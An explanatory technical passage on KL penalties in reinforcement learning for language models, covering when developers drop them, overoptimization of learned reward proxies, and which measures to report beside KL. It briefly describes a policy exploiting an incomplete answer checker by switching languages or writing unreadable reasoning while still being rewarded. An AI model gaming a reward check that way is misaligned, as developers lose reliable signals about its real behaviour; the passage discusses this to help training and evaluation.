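Lambert says a KL penalty against a reference model is the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Developers often drop it when a program can check the answers, as in maths or coding. Olmo 3's RL stage and the *RL's Razor* experiments used no KL penalty, but the GRPO runs in *Retaining by Doing* used one with a coefficient of 0.05.

A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the policy drifts, so one of the main reasons for a KL penalty disappears. Without the penalty, training also doesn't need to run a reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty preserves variety when the original model is already capable, though it somewhat lowers training accuracy, and that it may hold back a weak model that needs to change a lot. According to *RL's Razor*,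 RL tends to stay fairly close to the original model even without a penalty.

In preference tuning, the reward is a learned proxy, and its errors are a strong reason to keep some limit on drift from the reference model. An automatic check can also be incomplete. If it looks only at the final answer to a maths problem, the policy gets the same reward even if it switches languages halfway through or writes an explanation nobody can follow. *Benefits and Pitfalls* also finds that variety keeps declining without a KL penalty.

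Another option is to limit drift from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. PPO does this implicitly, and Gao and colleagues found that it seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. But limiting each update doesn't limit the total drift. If 100 updates each move the policy 0.01 nats in the same direction, it ends up about 100 nats from where it started.

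### What to report beside KL

The following measures cover changes that an average KL can hide. A developer should also run them on the reference model and, where possible, on the pretrained model, since earlier training may already have caused some of the losses.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Held-out abilities | Scores on tasks outside the training data, listed separately |
| Variety | Differences in meaning among several responses to the same prompt, for all responses and for correct ones |
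| Response length | The average and the spread, for each type of prompt |
| Worst-case prompts | The rate of bad answers on high-risk prompts, and the responses with the largest drift |

Abilities need separate scores because they can move in opposite directions. *CapTrack* (2026), which compares general training data with legal data, reports that training on the general data slightly worsened instruction following but improved the format of answers. An average of the two scores could show no change.

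Counting different words is not enough to measure variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's vocabulary in story writing became more varied while its stories became more alike.

Finding rare failures takes either many prompts or well-chosen ones. If a policy fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. It is more efficient to write prompts for situations where a bad answer would do the most harm and to sample several responses to each.
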